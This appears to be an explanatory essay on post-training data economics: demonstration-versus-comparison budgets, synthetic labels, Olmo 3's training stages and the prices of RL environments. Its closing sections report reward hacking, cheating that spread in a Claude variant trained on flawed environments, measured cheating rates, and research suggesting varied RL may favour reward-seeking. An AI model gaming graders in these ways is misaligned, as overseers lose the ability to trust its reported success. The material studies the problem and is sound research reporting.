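Labelling with a model can cost about as much as hiring crowdworkers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* puts the cost of GPT-5.2 Pro at about $0.36 per example, assuming 10,000 tokens for each, which is close to what the researchers paid for three crowdworkers' labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), the ordinary GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 TikTok comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each, compared with 8.3 cents for a human label. Even for simple labelling jobs like these, the choice of model and the amount of text it processes can evidently change the price by a factor of several hundred.

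### Splitting 10,000 dollars

Suppose a team has a budget of $B$ and spends a share $r$ of it on demonstrations at a price $c_d$, and the rest on comparisons at a price $c_c$. It gets

$$n_d = \frac{rB}{c_d}, \qquad n_c = \frac{(1-r)B}{c_c}.$$

With $10,000, and prices of $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, the options include:

| Share spent on demonstrations | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
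|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 |
| 75% | 7,500 | 3,731 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 7,463 |
| 25% | 2,500 | 11,194 |
| 0% | 0 | 14,925 |

Raghavendra and colleagues tested these five shares in more than 1,000 training runs, with budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. Each model was trained on one of the four skills from their SFT results described earlier (summaries, helpful answers, precise instructions and school mathematics), first with SFT and then, in most runs, with DPO. At first the researchers assumed that both kinds of example cost the same, so that the results would not depend on prices at the time.

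Below 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked best. As the budget grew, the best mixtures had more comparisons. On three of the four skills, 5,000 examples that were one-quarter demonstrations did as well as 20,000 that were three-quarters demonstrations.

The researchers then varied the relative prices of demonstrations and comparisons for mathematics and instruction following, from a demonstration costing ten times as much as a comparison to costing a fifth as much. Most of a larger budget was still better spent on comparisons unless demonstrations were much cheaper. For the $10,000 budget above, this suggests a split like the one in the row with 2,500 demonstrations.

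Those prices are for short answers. If a demonstration takes half an hour to write and costs $15.50, and a comparison with reasons costs $3, the same money buys either 645 demonstrations or 161 demonstrations and 2,500 comparisons. Even the first option provides fewer than 1,000 demonstrations, so the advantage of buying comparisons is less certain here than in the table.

Spending nothing on demonstrations went badly, especially for mathematics. The base model often answered a problem with a bare number or phrase, even when told to work step by step in a set format. DPO penalises a model for moving far from its starting point, which here was a model that rarely reasoned in steps. After 10,000 comparisons the model reasoned a little more, but it still didn't follow the format or get many more answers right. Replacing 10% of those comparisons with demonstrations solved most of the problem,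 and the researchers put the benefit of such a small share at 15 to 20% on mathematics tests.

For summaries and precise instructions, comparisons alone eventually helped the larger models. The case for comparisons is weaker in mathematics, where even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone. The researchers also assumed that suitable requests were already available, which leaves out the cost of learning which tasks people want.

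### How exact does the split need to be?

Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on the same four skills. Instead of looking for the best split, they measured how far a team can move from it before the results suffer. If $P(r)$ is the score when a share $r$ goes to demonstrations, the acceptable splits are

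$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, r : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon) \max_{r'} P(r') \,\}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a split is acceptable if it keeps at least 90% of the best score. On most tasks, acceptable splits covered 55 to 75% of the range from no demonstrations to only demonstrations, usually in one unbroken stretch. Any unbroken stretch longer than half the range must include the even split. The widths are averages over several budgets, so the even split won't always be acceptable, but it is a reasonable default for a team that can't run its own tests.

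This is consistent with the finding that a good split can be worth four times as much data, because scores rise slowly at large budgets. As an invented example, suppose that a model trained with the better split scores 72 with 5,000 examples and 78 with 20,000, while one trained with the worse split needs 20,000 to reach 72. With 20,000 examples, the worse split's score is 92% of the better one's and counts as acceptable, even though the better split reaches the same score with a quarter of the examples.

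A 10% tolerance is generous, and on some tasks it rules out very little. One Qwen model scored about 2.0 on helpfulness before any training and about 2.3 afterwards, so even the untrained model was almost within the tolerance. Wang and colleagues also excluded budgets below 5,000 examples because the results varied too much to compare, so their findings don't bear on the advice to buy only demonstrations when the budget is very small.

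Larger models usually had a wider range of acceptable splits, partly because a higher best score allows a larger absolute drop within the same percentage. The range also widened as demonstrations became more expensive relative to comparisons. The overall pattern held when reinforcement learning replaced DPO, though those results were noisier.

To improve on a default split, the researchers suggest training the smallest model in a family at five different splits, then training the large model at the midpoint of the small model's acceptable range. In their data, this brought the large model within 10% of its best score 97.1% of the time, and within 5% 94.3% of the time.

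The procedure saves computing but not annotation. Testing all five splits at full size requires a full budget's worth of demonstrations and another of comparisons. The team with $10,000 would have to buy $20,000 of data to learn how to divide its budget. The researchers estimate that training costs at most $0.0003 per example, compared with $0.50 to $1.00 for a human annotation. The search therefore makes most sense for a team that already has suitable data, as these researchers did, or that gets it from a model.

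### Choosing which pairs to label

A team can also get more from the same number of comparisons by choosing them carefully. Eight answers to one request form 28 pairs. Labelling all of them at $0.67 each would cost almost $19, and many would teach the model little because the two answers are nearly the same. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many answers, which is cheap, and paying people to label only the most informative pairs.

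They measure success by how far the DPO-trained model falls short of the best possible one under the RLHF objective, which rewards preferred answers and penalises drift. With $n$ labelled pairs, and under their assumptions, this shortfall is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n} \, \mathrm{tr}\big(I \, \Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big).$$

The matrix $I$ describes how strongly each change in the model's parameters affects its answers. $\Sigma_D$ describes how much information the chosen pairs provide about each of those changes, and $\Sigma_D^{\dagger}$ is its inverse, or the closest substitute when no exact inverse exists. The trace, written $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. It is large when the pairs provide little information about changes that strongly affect the answers. Choosing pairs that halve the trace therefore helps about as much as doubling the number of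 labels.

The ideal choice of answers to annotate depends on the final model, which doesn't exist yet, so Han and colleagues calculate it from the SFT model instead. In simulations, this worked almost as well as knowing the ideal choice in advance. Concentrating the budget on the answers the model was most likely to write worked badly.

They also tried the method on language models. With only 175 labelled pairs of film-review texts, it improved the trade-off between positive sentiment and drift from the original model. In a second experiment, they used it to choose 50% or 60% of a pool of 160,800 existing comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting models to ones trained on an arbitrary selection of the same size, but an arbitrary selection is a weak baseline. Labelling half of the pool would still cost about $54,000 at $0.67 per comparison. The method can pick both the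 most useful requests and the most useful pairs from a pool, but it can't add kinds of request that the pool lacks.

### Models as writers and raters

*Self-Instruct* (2022) popularized having models write their own training data. It says people find instruction data hard to write because they need creativity to think of new tasks and expertise to solve them. According to *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), the method starts with 175 instructions written by people. A base model writes new instructions based on these, along with answers, and a filter removes poor or repetitive ones. The model is then trained on the rest.

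Alpaca's training data used the same method to generate requests, but the answers came from text-davinci-003, a much stronger model than the one being trained. People now usually call this distillation. In the earlier cost formula, it cuts both the price of each example and the fixed cost of devising each task. But the tasks are still limited to those a model comes up with when it starts from 175 examples.

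Models began to replace human raters at about the same time. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with a model making the comparisons. Lambert traces the term to Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI, which has two stages. First, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, such as whether an answer encourages violence, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten answers. Then a model compares pairs of answers using a randomly chosen principle, and RLHF proceeds as usual. People write the principles, which can apply to many tasks.

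Lee and colleagues found that RLAIF and RLHF performed about equally well at summarising and at helpful and harmless dialogue. RLAIF could improve on an SFT model even when that same model supplied the ratings. This is some evidence that judging is easier than writing for models as well as for people, since the model's ratings evidently favoured better answers than it usually wrote.

According to Lambert, these methods became reliable only with models at about the level of GPT-4. Synthetic answers have since largely replaced human ones for SFT, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Academic studies often find that synthetic comparisons also work about as well as human ones, but the leading labs still treat their human comparisons as an important advantage over competitors. The labs publish little about this data, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the advantage comes from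 the comparisons themselves or from the requests that come with them.

### Human and synthetic comparisons for the same money

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, which leaves out the main attraction of synthetic data, its low price. Banerjee and colleagues compared equal budgets instead. A budget of $100 buys 76 human comparisons at $1.30 each, or about 9,800 synthetic ones at 1.02 cents each.

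For each synthetic example, an 8-billion-parameter model was given a randomly chosen persona and wrote a request and two answers. A 32-billion-parameter model then voted on the answers. Three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on either human or synthetic data, first by SFT on the preferred answers and then by DPO. A separate judge model compared each trained model's answers with reference answers to 2,048 requests. The win rate is the share of requests on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer.

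Synthetic data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which results stopped improving or got worse. When the budget reached $1,000, Olmo 3 7B's helpfulness win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. The researchers think data quality was the limit, since the same small model wrote every example and the same judge evaluated it.

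With human data, the models trained for helpfulness barely improved on budgets of up to $1,000. At $13,000, which bought 10,000 comparisons, two of the three did better than with any amount of synthetic data. On summarisation, human data never caught up. Llama 3.1 8B reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data, against 59% with $13,000 of human data. For Qwen 2.5 7B, small amounts of human data did more harm than good:

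| Human comparisons of summaries | Cost (dollars) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 41% |
| 76 | 100 | 33% |
| 230 | 300 | 20% |
| 769 | 1,000 | 28% |
| 6,000 | 7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | 15,600 | 53% |

Qwen could already summarise fairly well, and the researchers suspect that a small training set disturbed this ability before there was enough data to improve it. The other two models had almost no summarising ability to lose.

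The source of the human data mattered a great deal. HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed explicit guidelines, steadily improved helpfulness. A dataset that inferred preferences from the scores of Reddit comments made all three models worse than no training. People upvote comments for being funny or early as well as helpful, and Reddit comments aren't written like an assistant's answers.

Mixing human and synthetic data didn't help either. When 95 to 99% of a $13,000 budget went to human comparisons, Llama's win rate on summarisation was between 52 and 56%, lower than with either source alone. Synthetic comparisons are so much cheaper that even if 90% of the money for helpfulness data goes to people, the mixture contains about 14 synthetic comparisons for every human one. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, cites studies that got better results by sending the hard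 cases to people and the rest to a model, an approach Banerjee and colleagues did not try.

Their results are good evidence that a team with a few hundred dollars should start with synthetic data, but they understate its full cost. Tülu 3 8B wrote the data after SFT on about a million requests, and the price of a cent or two excludes the cost of that training. As with converted datasets, the examples are cheap because someone else has already paid for most of the work. Generating the data with a stronger model might also raise the plateau, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger than this one.

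### Inherited errors and model judges

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human comparisons as noisy but not very biased, and synthetic ones as less noisy but more biased. Collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias. Suppose a judge picks the wrong answer at random 30% of the time. A majority of 32 independent votes will be right about 99% of the time. If the judge instead picks the wrong answer because it always prefers a confident tone, all 32 votes will be wrong, and the student model will learn to sound confident.

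The votes in *Human or Synthetic?* matched the majority 92% of the time on helpfulness and 88% on summaries. This agreement shows that the judge had little noise, but it does not measure the judge's bias. Lambert notes that models also tend to prefer their own answers to those of other models.

Model judges are a problem for the evidence as well as the training. Banerjee and colleagues used one model to label the training data and another to score the results. If the two models share a bias that people don't, synthetic data will look better than it is. The researchers checked the scoring model against two members of their own team on 50 comparisons per task. The model agreed with the two people 66 to 78% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. A preference for long answers, at least,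 can't explain the result, because the models trained on synthetic data wrote much shorter answers than those trained on human data.

Raghavendra and colleagues likewise used GPT-4o to judge summaries and the helpfulness of answers. Their mathematics and instruction-following results are more reliable because a program can check the answers.

Synthetic requests can also be less varied than they look. Even with random personas, Banerjee and colleagues' generator often reused a few standard openings. The researchers discarded any text containing a five-word phrase that appeared in more than 5% of the others, and their cleaning steps together removed about half of what the model had written. Repeatedly training models on their own output can make this worse by causing model collapse, in which rare facts and styles disappear first. Lambert thinks developers can largely avoid this by filtering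 the data, removing duplicates, using several different teacher models and mixing in human text.

Another difficulty is that a student trained on a stronger model's answers learns to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, mistakes included. Suppose, as a simplification, that the student goes wrong at any given token with probability 0.0001 and never recovers. An answer of 1,000 tokens will then contain about 50 wrong tokens on average, compared with 0.1 if the student recovered at once. Developers can reduce the problem by having the student write the answers and the teacher score each token, so that the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. Lambert cautions that the theory behind this applies to language models only by analogy, though the method works well in practice.

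None of this helps the developer of the strongest model much, because there is no better teacher to copy. Lambert describes a partial substitute in which the model learns from itself. The developer gives it a hint, such as a note about a bug in its code, and then trains it to produce the same answer without the hint. But a person or a program still has to spot the bug. Human work therefore remains most valuable on problems that models can't yet judge reliably, where it is also most expensive.

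### One skill at a time

These budget studies don't show whether comparisons on a few tasks can replace demonstrations on many, the question that matters most for the argument against listing tasks. Raghavendra and colleagues trained a separate model for each skill so that training on one wouldn't affect the results for another. Wang and colleagues did the same and tested each model on requests like those in its training data. They list performance on unfamiliar tasks as an open question, and warn that it tends to improve less predictably as the budget grows. Banerjee and colleagues likewise trained for helpfulness and summarisation separately. Studies like these can show whether comparisons of summaries are a better use of the budget than more example summaries.

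The advice could depend on whether the threshold of 1,000 examples applies to each task separately. For the 1,836 tasks in Flan 2022, $10,000 would buy about five short demonstrations per task. If the threshold is per task, a team with that many tasks would have to spend about $1.8 million on demonstrations before comparisons became worthwhile. If training on one task also helps with related ones, the team might reach the threshold after a few thousand examples in total. The single-skill results don't indicate which is closer to the truth.

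A direct test would not be expensive. Researchers could spend $10,000 on 10,000 demonstrations spread over 100 tasks and train one model on them. For the same amount, they could train a second model on 2,500 demonstrations and about 11,200 comparisons, all from 25 of those tasks. They would then test both on tasks that neither had seen. If the second model did as well as the first, that would be good evidence that preference feedback can make up for having fewer tasks. They would also need a third model, trained on 10,000 demonstrations from the same 25 tasks, to separate the effect of the comparisons from the effect of having fewer tasks.

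## How do current training pipelines cover many tasks?

Current pipelines mostly reuse requests from public datasets and have strong models write the answers, then add reinforcement learning on problems that a program or another model can grade. Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has the fullest public record of this process. Its developers released the data, the code and a copy of the model after each stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

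The recipe comes from Tülu 3 (2024), which put existing Llama models through SFT, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the institute applied Tülu 3's practices to the previous Olmo models and extended the last stage. Olmo 3 kept the order and added rewards for code and general chat. Some developers use a different order. Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model, goes through reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a final alignment stage, according to *Represented but misread* (2026).

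Olmo 3 Think is the version that reasons at length before it answers. Its 7-billion-parameter model trained on three sets:

| Stage | Size | Source of the answers | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,268,468 examples | mostly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, two Chinese reasoning models | imitation |
| DPO | 200,000 pairs | a large and a small Qwen 3 model | the large model's answer always wins |
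| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 requests | Olmo 3 itself | programs for 80% of requests, a judge model for 20% |

### Two million answers written by models

About 42% of the SFT examples are mathematics and science, 30% are programming, and 20% are chat or precise instructions, such as a request with a word limit. The rest cover safety, other languages and tables. The set is less varied than its size suggests, because the largest source has 752,997 examples but only about 47,000 mathematics problems, each appearing 16 times with different worked answers.

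Only about 8% of the examples come from sources that collected requests from people: WildChat (real conversations with a chatbot), OpenAssistant and Aya. The developers kept only the requests from these sources and had DeepSeek R1 write new answers with reasoning, replacing those that volunteers had written for OpenAssistant and Aya.

To decide what to include, Ettinger and colleagues started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one other source at a time. Adding examples with precise instructions raised the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows such instructions, from 35.7 to 70.4, but lowered a coding score from 35.4 to 25.0. Adding examples of chat requests raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended requests, from 19.0 to 38.5. Each addition also made the training set larger, so the gains aren't due to the type of data alone.

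Nearly every source helped on at least one test, and the final mixture includes some of each. In practice, the developers' benchmarks largely served as a list of tasks to cover, since these experiments would have been unlikely to reveal the value of a kind of request that no benchmark measured. The developers also sorted requests by topic, using the categories from Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT, and cut topics they considered irrelevant, such as requests for images.

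### Comparisons that nobody judged

For each request in the DPO stage, Qwen 3 32B wrote one answer and Qwen 3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, wrote another. The developers labelled the larger model's answer as preferred, without having people or models compare the two. They call this delta learning because the useful information is in the difference between the answers.

In a test on a 7-billion-parameter SFT model, further SFT on a larger model's answers lowered the average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one, instead raised the score to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the preferred answers were no better than the model's earlier training data, but that the model could still learn from the contrast with worse answers.

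This makes comparisons almost free, but it relies on the larger model nearly always being better, which is a safe assumption for a hard mathematics problem but less so for a poem. The method also can't teach a preference that neither model's answers reflect, such as a particular company's idea of a good complaint summary.

This stage still uses the old instruction mixtures. FLAN supplied 19,660 of the 200,000 requests, nearly 10%, though its original short answers were dropped. Another 32,778 came from UltraFeedback, an earlier preference dataset. Most of the rest came from the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct, a version that answers without long reasoning.

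### What each stage added

The scores below are for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. Version 3.1 is the same model after reinforcement learning continued from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
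| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

Reinforcement learning helped most with precise instructions. IFBench uses constraints that were not in training, so the gain of over 30 points after DPO is good evidence of generalisation, at least from some checkable constraints to others. On open-ended requests, DPO added 9.5 points, but reinforcement learning erased the whole gain. The PopQA score changed similarly and ended below its SFT level. This resembles the alignment tax on InstructGPT, except that here performance fell on the kind of request that InstructGPT's training had helped with.

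In a separate experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, the SFT version averaged 70.1 on ten benchmarks. Adding DPO raised this to 72.7, adding reinforcement learning instead raised it to 71.9, and using both raised it to 74.1. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

The extra training for version 3.1 took 21 days on 224 processors, which would cost about $226,000 at the $2 per processor-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use. They estimate the total cost of the earlier 32-billion-parameter Think model, including its base model, at $2.75 million.

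### Why automatic checks bring back the task list

A reward model can score an answer to any request, but an automatic check works only on the problems it was built for. To train with automatic checks, someone has to supply the problems, a setting where the model can work on them, and a way to tell whether it succeeded.

Olmo 3's checks vary by task. For mathematics, a program compares the model's answer with a known one. For precise instructions, a separate function tests each constraint, and the model earns a reward of 1 only if it meets them all. For programming, the answer has to pass a set of tests. Many of the programming problems came without tests, so the developers had a model rewrite those problems, solve them and write the tests. They kept a problem if its solution passed more than 80% of its tests, and deleted the tests that the solution failed. This takes little work, but if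 the solution was wrong, some of the deleted tests may have been right.

The problem also has to be the right difficulty. Olmo 3's training method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which, like the algorithm in Sagtani and Garg's experiment, learns from differences in score between several answers to the same request. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ out of $G$ answers, the training signal for that answer is

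$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j.$$

Suppose two of eight answers pass a check and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the two correct answers get a signal of 0.75 and the other six get −0.25. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the others less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing. With a chance $q$ of passing on each independent attempt, the probability of getting a useful group is

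$$P = 1 - q^G - (1-q)^G.$$

| Chance of passing | Useful groups with 8 attempts | Useful groups with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 30% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 95% | 34% | 96% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The developers removed problems that the 7-billion-parameter model already solved in at least six of eight attempts. A set of graded problems therefore becomes less useful for training as the model improves, and developers have to keep adding harder ones.

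InternBootcamp (2025) trained models on subsets of 8 to 512 reasoning tasks from a pool of 704, and performance kept improving as the number of tasks grew. Supervised training on Flan 2022 showed the same trend. Each InternBootcamp task is a type of problem, with one program that generates new cases and another that checks the answers. This works for logic puzzles, because a program can generate a new puzzle with a known solution, but not for tasks such as writing a business plan.

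### What the leading laboratories disclose

The leading laboratories publish much less about their training tasks. Their most recent disclosures are about base models. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the pretraining losses of successive Claude models, after OpenAI had shared similar figures. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports both sets, with each model's score on a general index of capability:

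| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text but scored well below o3. Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan added that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ calculations in training.

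Outsiders can't tell from losses, compute totals, or the models themselves which tasks the reinforcement learning used, how many there were, or who wrote the checks. *Represented but misread* compares only the base and finished versions of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with downloadable weights, but it follows the changes in the Olmo and Apertus models stage by stage.

Some of the missing detail comes from the companies that supply the tasks. In 2026, Barber and Denain gathered answers for the research group Epoch AI from 18 people at startups that build training environments, newer AI companies and leading laboratories. Even the suppliers often don't know whether a customer uses their product for reinforcement learning or to generate demonstrations. Laboratories are also building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

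### What a training environment costs

An environment is the setting in which a model acts, such as a copy of a shopping website, a spreadsheet program or a folder of code. In this field, a "task" is a single problem with its grader, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates. I'll call this a graded problem, because it is closer to one training example than to a kind of request such as translation.

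| Item | Price reported to Barber and Denain |
|---|---|
| Graded problem | usually $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The website figure came from SemiAnalysis, a research firm. Many of the others come from people who sell environments and benefit if high prices seem normal. The range for a graded problem is more reliable than most, because a researcher at a newer AI company confirmed it. The only sources for the premium for exclusive use are two founders. Barber and Denain also cite Mechanize's estimate that each problem uses about $2,400 of computing during training, which would mean that a cheap, badly made problem wastes more money than it saves. Mechanize builds environments,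 so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the logic is sound if the estimate is roughly right.

One copy of a program can support hundreds of problems. If it supports 200, the $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,500 to the cost of each problem, and a $20,000 website adds $100. An expert demonstration cost $333 in the earlier estimate, and a graded problem costs anywhere from roughly the same to several times more. But the model can attempt a graded problem many times and learn from answers that no expert wrote.

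At these prices, Olmo 3's 104,869 reinforcement learning requests would have cost between $21 million and $210 million. The real replacement cost would be lower, because most of the requests are mathematics problems and short instructions, which are much cheaper to make than a simulated office. But a project that spent $2.75 million on computing could not have bought them on this market, and it reused 13 existing datasets instead.

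A leading laboratory can afford graded problems for a long list of tasks. Twenty problems for each of the 18,797 work tasks in O*NET would cost $75 million to $750 million, not counting the environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

Developers can also have a model simulate the environment. To teach Olmo 3 Instruct to use software tools, Ettinger and colleagues collected 22,600 records of a model using a real service for searching scientific papers, but these involved only eight functions. They then had models generate 200,000 more exchanges covering 42,600 functions, including the user's request and the tool's reply. The generated records are far more varied, but their tool replies are made up by a model, and real tools can fail in unexpected ways, so the developers used both.

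### Faulty environments and cheating

Barber and Denain's respondents were more worried about quality than price. Mercor's chief executive described a shortage of experts, but one founder said that finding them isn't very hard and that the difficulty is in managing them and checking their work. One buyer, a laboratory researcher, said that many copies of websites were too buggy to be useful, and another buyer found it hard to make sure that contractors weren't using language models to do the work.

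The most common worry was reward hacking, in which a model passes the check without doing the task. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look through the project's later versions and copy the fix. Like a reward model that overrates long answers, an automatic check can make the same mistake every time. Sellers said that making a grader robust takes many rounds of revision.

Cheating can also spread from one graded problem to others. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model then cheated in many other tests. On requests unrelated to grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to help with such requests by telling it that it would be graded and making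 the grader visible.

The newest models cheat less, though rates differ widely. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan, a security startup, tested models in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each did so in 4.1%. Models from several other developers had rates above 10%.

### Requests with no automatic check

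Programming is among the easiest kinds of work to check, but a test still covers only part of what matters. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests, but some make better design choices. Scientific theories are even harder to check. *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* points out that Copernicus's model of the planets made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's, so a check on accuracy would have rewarded the wrong theory. If the Earth orbits the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody measured that shift until 1838.

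For such requests, developers still need a person or a model to judge the answers. One option is to give the judge a rubric, a list of written criteria to apply to each answer. A rubric for the suitcase complaint might require the summary to mention the missing bag and the two hours on hold, and to invent nothing. Katya's colleagues at Mercor were writing criteria like these. A rubric breaks a vague judgement into several easier ones, but if each request needs its own rubric, the work of writing them grows with the number of requests.

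Olmo 3's developers used a more general version. About 20% of the requests in reinforcement learning were general chat, and Qwen 3 32B scored the quality of the answers from 0 to 1, sometimes by comparing them with a reference answer. The developers also trained one 7-billion-parameter model on precise instructions alone and another on the full mixture. The first model's AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose, while the second reached a similar IFEval score and kept its AlpacaEval score.

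Ettinger and colleagues credit the judge, which kept rewarding well-formed chat answers. That is plausible, but the full mixture also added mathematics and code, so the experiment doesn't isolate the judge's effect. With the same mixture, the larger model's AlpacaEval score fell despite the judge.

Some developers go back to demonstrations when a good answer is easy to produce but hard to grade. One of Barber and Denain's respondents said SFT is more practical in such cases because it needs only one good example, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts and a reliable way to tell which are better.

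### Does more variety favour reward-seeking?

Adding environments may also have an unwelcome effect on what a model learns. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, in which the model works out what the grader rewards and provides that, whatever the user asked for.

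Training on more environments could favor general strategies over narrow tricks. If a developer splits 1,000 training updates evenly across 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them has 100 chances to be rewarded. With 1,000 environments, it has one chance. A strategy that works everywhere has 1,000 chances in both cases, so its relative advantage grows with the number of environments. The same reasoning applies to good general habits, such as reading the request carefully, which FLAN's varied training was meant to teach.

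A trait can spread this way even if no reward depends on it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a very simple artificial policy with GRPO and rewarded only the quality of its actions. Traits that tended to occur alongside quality became more common, and traits that tended to occur without it became rarer. A trait absent from all available actions could not change. Reward-seeking would therefore have to appear in at least some of a model's answers before training could strengthen it.

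*Physics of RL* reached a similar hypothesis with an earlier toy model. In that model, reward-seeking that was very rare at the start could still dominate after training if the training was varied enough, and the rarer it was, the more variety was needed. Both toy models leave out most of what happens in a real language model, so they show that the effect is possible but don't establish how large it is.

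Limited evidence from Olmo 3 points the other way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate a test that Apollo Research and OpenAI had run on versions of o3. The test teaches a model that its grader wants one thing and that someone else, such as its users, wants another, then measures which side the model takes. In the original study, versions with more reinforcement learning sided more with the grader, but Olmo 3 showed no such effect.

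This was a course project on a much smaller model, whose reinforcement learning covered only four broad kinds of request. It also compared different amounts of training, while the prediction is about variety. Testing the prediction would require training models on more or fewer environments with the same compute. A pool like InternBootcamp's, which already has subsets of 8 to 512 tasks, would be a good place to start.
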